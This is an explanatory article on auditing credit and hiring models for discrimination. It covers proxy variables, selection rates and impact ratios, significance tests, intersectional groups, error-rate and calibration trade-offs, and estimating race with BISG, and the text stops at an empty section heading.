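# Bias audits of lending and hiring models, and what explanation methods can and cannot show about discrimination

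## Background: how a model can discriminate without being told anyone's race or sex

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a decision system's outcomes or behaviour differ between groups such as races, sexes or age bands. Auditors run these tests on the models that lenders and employers use to score applicants. Lenders keep race and sex out of these models to comply with the law, and employers increasingly remove names from résumés before screening them. Gaps between groups still appear. Some reflect real differences in applicants' finances or experience, and others come from the way the model learned its task. An outside observer can't easily tell which is which.

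### What the models take in and put out

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which assigns points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes one. Earnest employees chose the variables and weights by hand, hypothesizing that they would predict default, and applicants with higher totals got better interest rates. Earnest also used "knockout rules" to reject applicants before the model had scored their full applications. An auditor has to test these rules too, since they can be harmful even when the model is not.

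A tree ensemble replaces the table of points with many small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and combines their results into an estimated probability of default. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a stand-in from the same inputs with XGBoost, a popular program for tree ensembles. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the stand-in ranked the defaulter as riskier about two times in three. This leaves plenty of room for errors that affect some groups more than others.

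Hiring models work on text. A résumé ranker takes a résumé and some details of the job and produces a score or a ranking. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, trained one to predict whether an applicant will get a callback. More recently, employers have begun to give the job description and the résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask it to assess the applicant. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models in this role. In one set-up, the model compares two résumés and names the better one or declares a tie. In the other, it scores each résumé from 1 to 100, and the top scorers are shortlisted.

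Each system's training data matters. A credit model usually learns from whether past borrowers repaid their loans, while a résumé ranker often learns from recruiters' past choices. A general language model has usually not been trained on the employer's records, so any link it makes between a hobby and a good hire comes from the text it was originally trained on.

### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

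A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids lenders or employers to base certain decisions. In US credit law, these include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A proxy variable, or proxy, is an input that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one. The textbook example is the postcode, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives a less obvious example, the length of a credit history, which can stand in for age because a 25-year-old cannot have been borrowing for thirty years. Credit history length also helps to predict repayment. Many proxies similarly combine legitimate predictive information with information about a protected attribute, so banning them makes a model less accurate.

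Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, or of a proxy used in its place. In one lending example, from the congressional hearings that preceded the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders required single women to produce a male co-signer for a mortgage (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). In hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company denied this and settled. In US lending, disparate treatment does not require proof of prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*.

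Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, which Earnest denies. *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks* (Grabowicz, 2022) gives a hiring example, an upper-body strength requirement for firefighters that turns away more women than men. The employer has a justification if the work needs that strength, but the gap is disparate impact if the requirement is stricter than the work needs. The law in force determines which justifications count.

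Machine learning blurs the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. A model can learn to use postcode as a substitute for race even if nobody at the lender chose it for that purpose. Sharma notes that one can argue such a model engages in disparate treatment, even though its developers deleted every protected attribute.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its influence

Researchers call the practice of leaving out protected attributes "fairness through unawareness". According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), it reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient because proxies for those attributes remain.

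The outcomes in the training data can reflect bias against a group. If recruiters favoured men, the callback data is skewed towards men. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model to predict performance reviews written by a manager with a bias against women. Lending data can have the same problem when a new model is trained to copy old decisions, and the Massachusetts settlement alleges that Earnest designed one of its later models, at least in part, to do that. Repayment records seem less biased, but they are incomplete because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The missing data does not always hurt the group that lenders used to reject. Kumar and colleagues cite theoretical work in which, under certain conditions, a model trained only on approved borrowers ends up favouring that group.

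When race and sex are removed from a model's inputs, the remaining inputs can still predict them. Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. They paired men's and women's résumés that were similar in experience, degree, field and skills, so that occupation would not reveal gender, and then trained classifiers to predict it. They scored each classifier by how often it correctly ranked a random pair of one man and one woman, so guessing would score 0.5. With nothing removed, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.85. After the researchers removed names, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress", it still scored 0.75, and a stronger language model scored 0.82 on the same text. They had to delete the 40,000 most predictive features to lower the score to 0.54, and their screening model began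 to lose accuracy well before that. They did not retrain the classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have predicted gender more accurately.

The model then learns the pattern through those inputs. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show this with a loan clerk who discriminates. The clerk sets each interest rate by the formula

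y = β₀ − x₁ − z

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z encodes race, positive for White applicants and negative for others. At equal salaries, then, White applicants pay less. The lender also holds a variable x₂ that codes the applicant's zip code, positive for wealthy neighbourhoods. The clerk ignores it. But x₂ correlates with race, with a correlation of r, while salary in this example does not.

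Now a developer deletes z and fits a linear model to the clerk's past rates. Once the model has accounted for salary, the part of the rates still unexplained is −z, and the best linear estimate of z that x₂ can supply is r·x₂ (with both variables scaled to the same spread). The result is

ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

The zip code had no part in the clerk's decisions. It has a weight in the model's, and the weight grows with r.

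As a hypothetical example, let the base rate be 8%, let half the applicants be White, and let z and x₂ each be +1 or −1. Suppose 80% of White applicants live in wealthy zip codes and 80% of the others do not, which gives r = 0.6. At an average salary, the clerk charged White applicants 7% and everyone else 9%. The model without race as an input charges 7.4% in wealthy zip codes and 8.6% elsewhere, an average of 7.64% for White applicants and 8.36% for the rest. Deleting race therefore helped, reducing the gap from 2 percentage points to 0.72. But it also raised the rate for White applicants in poor zip codes from 7% to 8.6%, although the clerk had never charged them more because of their address.

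In this example, r², or 36%, of the clerk's gap remains, and the share rises with more inputs. If the model uses five variables, each as closely tied to race as the zip code and otherwise unrelated to one another, 74% of the gap remains, although none of the five looks alarming on its own. Kumar and colleagues report a real example from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who found that the variables in US mortgage data together predict race better than the zip code does.

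Flexible models are better at finding such combinations. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes mortgage research in which switching from a traditional underwriting model to machine learning widened disparities between racial and ethnic groups, mainly because the new model could find relationships that a simpler one would miss. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) removed income from models of default on US unsecured consumer loans from 2007 to 2018, but much of the disparity between income groups returned through the interest rate, which already reflected an earlier lender's judgement of the borrower. Income is not a protected attribute, and the data recorded neither race nor sex, so the result supports the idea that other variables can stand in for a deleted one, but it does not measure racial or sex discrimination.

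### Amazon's recruiting tool

The case that made this problem widely known began in 2014, when a team at Amazon started building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, citing five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models tracked about 50,000 terms. They learned to give little weight to common programming skills, because nearly every applicant listed them, and to favour candidates who used verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

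By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not neutral between the sexes. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "captain of a women's chess club", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to neutralise those terms, but the people who spoke to Dastin said this did not guarantee that the models would not sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. As the loan clerk example suggests, removing one proxy shifts weight to whatever else predicts the group. Executives lost hope, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

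The Amazon case has been influential even though it rests on one news report with anonymous sources. Amazon released neither the models nor the data, so outsiders can't tell how large the penalty was. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

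### What an audit can gather

A model that can infer an applicant's group does not necessarily use it in its decisions. Tan and colleagues gave 18 language models nameless résumés that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested for identifying ethnicity did so almost perfectly, and the best- and worst-placed groups differed by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points, both in head-to-head wins and in how often a résumé took the top score. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) held the stated language constant and varied only prose about community life and interests. Its nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time, but when they scored the résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. This is weak evidence of fairness, because most of the models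 also shortlisted everybody, which leaves little to measure, but it is good evidence that inferring a group and using it in decisions need separate tests.

A model built without race or gender can also favor a group that one would expect it to hurt. The stand-in model that Coots and colleagues built this way overestimated the risk that women would default and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Among 79,251 loans from 2019, the platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which is consistent with women paying too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to any other racial group in the study. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but the researchers note that US fair lending law forbids lenders from doing this.

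An auditor therefore needs more than one kind of evidence. Outcomes show whether one group gets the favourable decision less often than another. Responses to altered applications show whether a decision changes when only the signal of group membership changes. The iTutorGroup case contains an accidental test of this kind. According to HR Dive, the EEOC's complaint said that an applicant was immediately rejected, reapplied about a day later with only a more recent date of birth, and was offered an interview. Inputs show which variables, alone or together, reveal the group. Explanations help show which inputs a given score depended on. Internals, the quantities a model computes between input and output, are evidence about whether the model represents the group at all and whether that representation affects its decision.

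An explanation method summarises what drives a trained model's decisions, either across all applicants or for a single one. The best known, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the model's output.

US lenders have a practical reason to use explanation methods, because they must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. But the reasons applicants receive may not be the true ones. Massachusetts alleges that Earnest's staff picked reasons from a list that at times left out educational variables the models were using, and that when the true reason was missing, staff chose another from the list.

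## Measuring outcomes group by group

An audit usually starts with outcomes, because comparing them takes only a record of who applied and each applicant's decision and group. If nobody recorded the group, the auditor has to estimate it. The auditor picks the decision and stage to examine, defines the pool of applicants, calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and checks whether chance could explain the gaps. The auditor then repeats these steps for combined groups, such as Black women. The arithmetic is easy, but the auditor can miss a large gap if the pool is wrong.

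### Choosing the decision and the pool

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision, so the auditor has to decide what counts as favourable. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. The models recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of those who applied for a position. Some employers instead sort the scores into three or five bands. If an employer interviews only the top band, its actual selection rate is much lower than the one in the vendor's records. Loans raise a similar problem, since an approval at a high interest rate still counts as an approval. A lender can approve two groups equally often but charge one of them more, so the auditor also has to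 compare prices.

The stage at which outcomes are measured matters because a gap at one stage can disappear by the end. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal regulations on hiring tests that date from 1978 (EEOC, 2024), agencies look at the whole process first. If it shows no adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, they usually leave the individual steps alone. That is too lenient for an audit of a model. If the model shortlists 45% of men and 30% of women, and interviewers then favour women enough to even out the hires, the model has still rejected women at a higher rate.

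The pool is the set of people whose outcomes the auditor counts. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. A filter rejects everyone with a recent career break, which removes 100 men and 400 women, and a model then selects half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women. An auditor who counts only the people the model scored finds a selection rate of 50% for both sexes. Among everyone who applied, the rates are 45% for men and 30% for women, so women's rate is two-thirds of men's. Similarly, an audit of the student lender Earnest that looked only at fully scored applications would have missed the effect of the lender's knockout rules.

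Selection rates can mislead even when they include every applicant. The Uniform Guidelines mention employers whose actions discourage one group from applying, and selection rates leave out people who never applied. The Guidelines also mention recruiting drives that bring in candidates who are not typical of their group.

Pooling different jobs can also hide gaps, because jobs where a group does well offset jobs where it does badly. Across all the applications from people who reported their race, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks reassuring. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended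 Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have got through.

An earlier audit had found no such problem. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (2020), Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined the company's source code and confirmed that every model had to pass a test for adverse impact before release. They also tried to trick the system into releasing a biased model, and failed. The two results are compatible because the company ran its test on a held-out set of past players, who can be quite different from the people who later apply for a particular job.

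New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which lets an auditor merge records from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, which the city's guidance does not require.

Auditors of lending models must also choose whether to compare all applicants or only qualified ones. According to Kumar and colleagues, higher courts in the US generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, because information about creditworthiness is usually available. With this comparison, auditors avoid blaming the lender for differences in income or debt. But the definition of "qualified" can also hide a gap between groups. If Earnest had counted as qualified only those applicants whose scores passed a cut-off,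 and the score included the default rate at the applicant's college, the comparison would have left out anyone rejected because of their college. It is safest to report the rates for both all applicants and qualified ones, and to define "qualified" without using the model's own score.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. Raghavan and Kim (2026) stress that the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to decide cases on it alone. They also consider it a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny.

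The rule's future is uncertain too. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a plan to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors could still calculate the impact ratio after a repeal, and New York City's rules separately require it.

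A ratio does not show whether the gap could be luck. For that, auditors often use a two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. If so, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors conventionally call a gap statistically significant when z falls outside that range.

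If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B, the approval rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.75. The lender approves 780 of 1,400 applicants overall, so the pooled approval rate p is 0.557. The standard error of the difference in rates is 0.0294, and z is 0.15 / 0.0294, or about 5.1. The table compares this case with two others.

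| Case | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional lender | 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 400 | 0.75 | 5.1 | Large gap, not chance: investigate |
| Small employer | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Too few people to tell: gather more data |
| National lender | 9,000 of 10,000 | 8,500 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 10.7 | Real gap, modest in size: decide whether it matters |

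The regional lender fails both tests. If it had approved group B at group A's rate, 60 more people in group B would have got loans, and chance is not a believable explanation for the difference. The two groups may differ in ways that matter for repayment, but the lender should have to explain the gap.

The small employer has the same ratio, but the evidence is very weak. One more selection from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. If a tool gave everyone a 50% chance of selection regardless of group, an audit of 20 people from each group would still produce a ratio below 0.8 about 46% of the time. For groups this small, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than z because it counts the possible ways of distributing the selections instead of relying on an approximation. By this test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 53% of the time. This doesn't clear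 the employer, because the data are consistent with group B's true rate being anywhere from about 46 percentage points lower than group A's to 16 points higher. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 85 applicants in each group for the gap to be statistically significant. When samples are this small, the Uniform Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

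A larger sample can also fail the four-fifths rule without giving an auditor much information. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents on invented applicants and found one ratio below 0.8 among 34 comparisons. In that comparison, a model selected 64.6% of profiles with names typical of Black women and 50% of those with names typical of White men, a ratio of 0.774. The gap was statistically significant in a separate test, but the paper warns that 24 hand-picked profiles are not a population of applicants, and that the four-fifths rule is easily triggered at this sample size because it ignores sampling error.

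The national lender passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, but an audit that reported only "pass" would be misleading. The gap is almost certainly real, and at group A's approval rate, 500 more people in group B would have got loans. The lender rejects 15% of group B and 10% of group A, so people in group B are one and a half times as likely to be turned down. The Uniform Guidelines say that a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Whether five percentage points is practically significant depends on the size of the loans and what else the applicants could get, and no test can settle that.

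The ratio and the test disagree because the ratio depends only on the two selection rates, while z also depends on how many people applied. With the rates and the groups' relative sizes held fixed, a hundred times as many applicants make z ten times as large, so a big enough lender will find that almost any gap is significant. The same gap also gives a lower ratio when the decision is more selective. A gap of five points gives a ratio of 0.94 when the rates are 90% and 85%, but only 0.5 when they are 10% and 5%. The rates, the gap in percentage points and the number of applicants are therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

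Testing many jobs produces false alarms, since about one in twenty jobs with no real gap will still show a significant one. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of 772 positions, counting a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and its gap was significant. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. This left 82 positions, the 10.6% mentioned earlier. They add that the uncorrected count may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

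### Combined groups

A model can select both sexes at the same rate and both races at the same rate, yet select Black women at a lower rate than Black men or White women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and an employer's model selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 White men and 60 White women. The selection rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so both ratios are exactly 1. But Black women's rate is only two-thirds that of Black men, a statistically significant gap (z ≈ 2.8). White men are at the same disadvantage relative to White women. An audit can detect these gaps only by comparing groups defined by both race and sex.

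New York City requires this comparison. In a hypothetical example from DCWP, no sex or race considered alone has a ratio below 0.8, but the tool selects 41.2% of Native American women and 52.2% of White men, a ratio of 0.789.

That figure rests on 17 women, of whom the tool selected seven. A z-test on DCWP's numbers gives a z of only 0.89, and selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Black men narrowly pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.806, but there are 226 of them and their z is about 2.5. The evidence of a real gap is therefore stronger for Black men than for these women, even though only the women's ratio fails the rule. The gap for Black men would still not be statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of 13 groups with White men.

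Splitting the pool makes each group smaller, so auditors are most likely to have too little data for combined groups. New York's rules let an auditor omit a category from the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary justifies the omission and gives the category's numbers. In DCWP's example, the auditor could omit Native American women. The rule prevents some meaningless ratios, but it also means an audit may never examine a small group that the tool treats badly. Combining several years of data for the same job is a better solution where the records and the tool allow it.

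### Tools that output scores

Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. New York's rules turn these scores into something like a selection rate:

scoring rate = (people in the group who score above the sample median) / (people in the group)

The median is the middle score of all the applicants in the audit. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. An auditor can calculate this ratio without knowing how the employer uses the scores, but it measures the gap between groups at the median, and few employers interview half of their applicants.

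Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show what this can miss, using two groups whose scores follow bell curves centred on 50. In one version, group A's scores have a standard deviation of 6 and group B's are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, about 4.8% of group A and 23.8% of group B get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.20. With a cut-off of 40, group B is disadvantaged instead, with 76% getting through compared with 95% of group A. Comparing average scores, as an early draft of the city's rules proposed, would not reveal these disparities, because the two averages are the same. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores, would miss them for the same reason.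 Kumar and colleagues describe that measure as having precedent in credit cases.

The problem also occurs in practice. A recruitment company gave Filippi and colleagues the scores of 77,460 candidates from ten models. The company used a cut-off of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an impact ratio of 0.88 at the median but 0.78 at the company's cut-off. The researchers checked each model for ethnicity and for gender, making 20 comparisons. Testing at the median and testing at the cut-off gave different results in four of them. In three of these, the median test missed a ratio below 0.8 at the cut-off. In the fourth, it flagged a group whose ratio at the cut-off was at least 0.8.

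An auditor who knows the cut-off should therefore use it and treat the tool as making a yes-or-no decision. If the cut-off varies or the employer has not set one, the auditor can calculate the ratio at every plausible cut-off and plot the results. Filippi and colleagues also propose single-number summaries, such as the share of possible cut-offs at which the ratio reaches 0.8. For candidates of two or more ethnicities in that model, the share was 66%. Neither approach fully reflects how candidates fare when a recruiter reads down a ranked list and stops partway, because each candidate's exact place then matters.

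### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were correct. If one group has a lower base rate, meaning a smaller share of its members would repay a loan if they got one, a lender that predicts perfectly will approve a smaller share of that group. Auditors therefore also compare the model's error rates across groups. The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among people who would default. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the gap between two groups' true positive rates, which it calls the equal opportunity difference.

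A credit score is calibrated for both groups if, among applicants with a predicted 90% chance of repaying, about 90% of each group repay. For yes-or-no decisions, a simpler related measure is the share of approved applicants in each group who repay.

Equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal repayment rates among approved applicants are all desirable, but a lender generally cannot achieve all three at once. In the table below, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The lender treats group A the same way throughout, and the other columns show three ways of treating group B, each of which equalises a different measure.

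| | Group A | B: same error rates | B: same repayment if approved | B: same selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 450 | 450 | 500 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 100 | 25 | 260 |
| Selection rate | 76% | 55% | 47.5% | 76% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 52% |
| Repayment among approved | 94.7% | 81.8% | 94.7% | 65.8% |

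When the error rates match, group B gets fewer loans and a larger share of its borrowers default. To raise group B's repayment rate to group A's without turning away more applicants who would repay, the lender has to approve group B's would-be defaulters at a quarter of the rate it approves group A's. Equal selection rates require lending to at least 260 people in group B who will default, even if the lender approves everyone in the group who would repay.

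The reason is a simple identity. If b is the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

repayment among approved = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

Groups with the same T and F but different values of b must get different answers, unless the lender never approves anyone who would default. A similar conflict affects calibrated scores. If a score gives each applicant's chance of repaying and is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Writing m₁ for the average score of people who would repay and m₀ for that of people who would default, this means

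b = b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀

For given values of m₁ and m₀, only one value of b satisfies the equation. So two groups with different base rates can't have the same average score among both repayers and defaulters. The exception is a perfect score, which gives every repayer 1 and every defaulter 0.

An auditor who checks enough measures will nearly always find one that makes a model look unfair to some group, and a lender can usually find one that makes it look fair. Choosing the measures before seeing the results removes some of the freedom to pick them for the results they give. The right measure still depends on the decision and on what the auditor can observe.

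### What lenders and employers can observe

Lenders have a relatively clear measure of success, since a borrower either repays or does not. Calibration is appealing here because a score that overstates a group's risk makes members of that group pay for defaults that will not happen. For example, the stand-in model that Coots and colleagues built overestimated the risk of lending to women. There is also a strong case for equal true positive rates, which protect people who would repay and come close to the courts' comparison of qualified applicants. Equal selection rates are harder to defend on their own, since a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off.

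Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they approve, so they can't calculate the true positive rate directly. In the column of the table with equal error rates, the lender rejects 450 people in group B and never learns that 50 of them would have repaid. Based on its records, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 50%, if all 450 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For group A the same calculation gives a range from 75% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the lender's records can't show which group's good applicants it rejects more often.

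A lender can narrow these ranges by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and seeing how many repay. A cheaper but less reliable method is to look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Those lenders chose their borrowers too, and the loans may have had different terms.

The repayment rate among approved applicants is easy to calculate but can mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In group A, half of the approved applicants have an 80% chance and half are certain to repay, so 90% repay overall. In group B, three-quarters have an 80% chance and a quarter are certain to repay, so 85% repay. The lender seems to have been more lenient with group B, although it applied the same standard to everyone. Comparing people with similar scores, especially those near the cut-off, avoids this mistake.

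Employers are in a harder position, because they often have no sound measure of who would do the job well. They see performance only for the people they hired, and reviews of that performance can carry the reviewer's bias. Other data can be an even weaker guide to job performance. For each job, pymetrics trained its model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. An auditor who measured error rates against those labels would learn how well the model recognises people who play like current staff, but little about whether it turns away people who would have been good at the job. Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the games measure job performance.

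Hiring audits have good reason to rely on selection rates, which can be calculated without any record of performance. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes this as the practical attraction of New York's impact ratio, but warns that equal ratios do not show that a tool judges qualifications accurately. For example, an employer could interview the 20 most qualified of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants chosen at random. The impact ratio would be 1, even though the most qualified women had no better chance of an interview than the least qualified.

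## Estimating group membership when it was not recorded

Auditors need to know each applicant's group to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, but lenders and employers often don't record it. An auditor can estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in those estimates can make a gap between groups look more than twice as large as it is, or hide most of it.

### Why the labels are missing

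US mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race, but other lenders generally may not ask for it (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*). They may, however, invite applicants to report it voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance, not to make the decision (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). In hiring, applicants can decline to answer, so the pymetrics study could compare races only among the applicants who had reported theirs.

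In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for developers who need such data to detect bias in high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and scoring credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. An employer can therefore use the exception to check a tool bought from a vendor for bias.

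The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise and secure the data, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also must not let other parties see the data, which complicates audits because an outside auditor might count as another party. A cautious company could run the calculations itself and share only group totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the company's group labels.

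Organisations that only use AI systems have no duty under Article 4a to look for bias. From 2 December 2027, developers of hiring and credit tools will have to examine their data for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review. The GDPR may also change. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments agreed their position on a separate package of data-law amendments on 21 October 2026. But the GDPR changes were still proposals on 17 November, when Turki (2026) described them in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

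### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used it in a case against a car-loan company that ended in a $98 million fine, according to Chen and colleagues. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) gives the calculation in this form:

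P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) · P(g | k)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the neighbourhood. The denominator adds up the same product for every group k, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.2% of the Black population and 0.05% of the White population. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood shares gives 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025 for White. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00025), or 0.8.

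The neighbourhood does not have to be mostly Black for this to be right. If the country has five White residents for every Black one, and the neighbourhood has only Black and White residents, 44% of its residents are Black. An auditor who used that 44% in the formula instead of the 0.2% would get a probability of 0.44, which is wrong because it counts the smaller size of the Black population twice, once in the surname figures and again in the neighbourhood figures.

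A variant called BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each product by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f. If 0.3% of Black people and 0.1% of White people have the applicant's first name, the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 0.8 to 0.92. The estimates often leave a person's group uncertain. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of a person named Diaz in the zip code 90403, who has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being White under BISG.

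BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) that this assumption can fail when the racial categories are broad. Asian Americans named Gupta, for example, are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. BIFSG also assumes that first names are unrelated to surnames and addresses within each group, which is less realistic. The census data have errors too. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) improves the estimates by adding voter-file data on which surnames occur in which places.

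A lender's applicants may also differ from the people who live around them. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*, a 1980 case that Sandy and colleagues cite, the plaintiff compared credit acceptance rates with the non-White share of the population across Atlanta's zip codes. The court held that this did not establish even an initial case of discrimination. In their study of about 500,000 consumers' credit scores, Sandy and colleagues used the racial make-up of both the residents and the mortgage applicants in each zip code.

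McCartan and colleagues checked BISG against North Carolina's voter file, which records the race that voters report. When they located addresses to the census block, the group BISG rated most likely was correct for 79.6% of voters. Labeling every voter White would already have been correct for about 71%.

### How wrong labels change the gap

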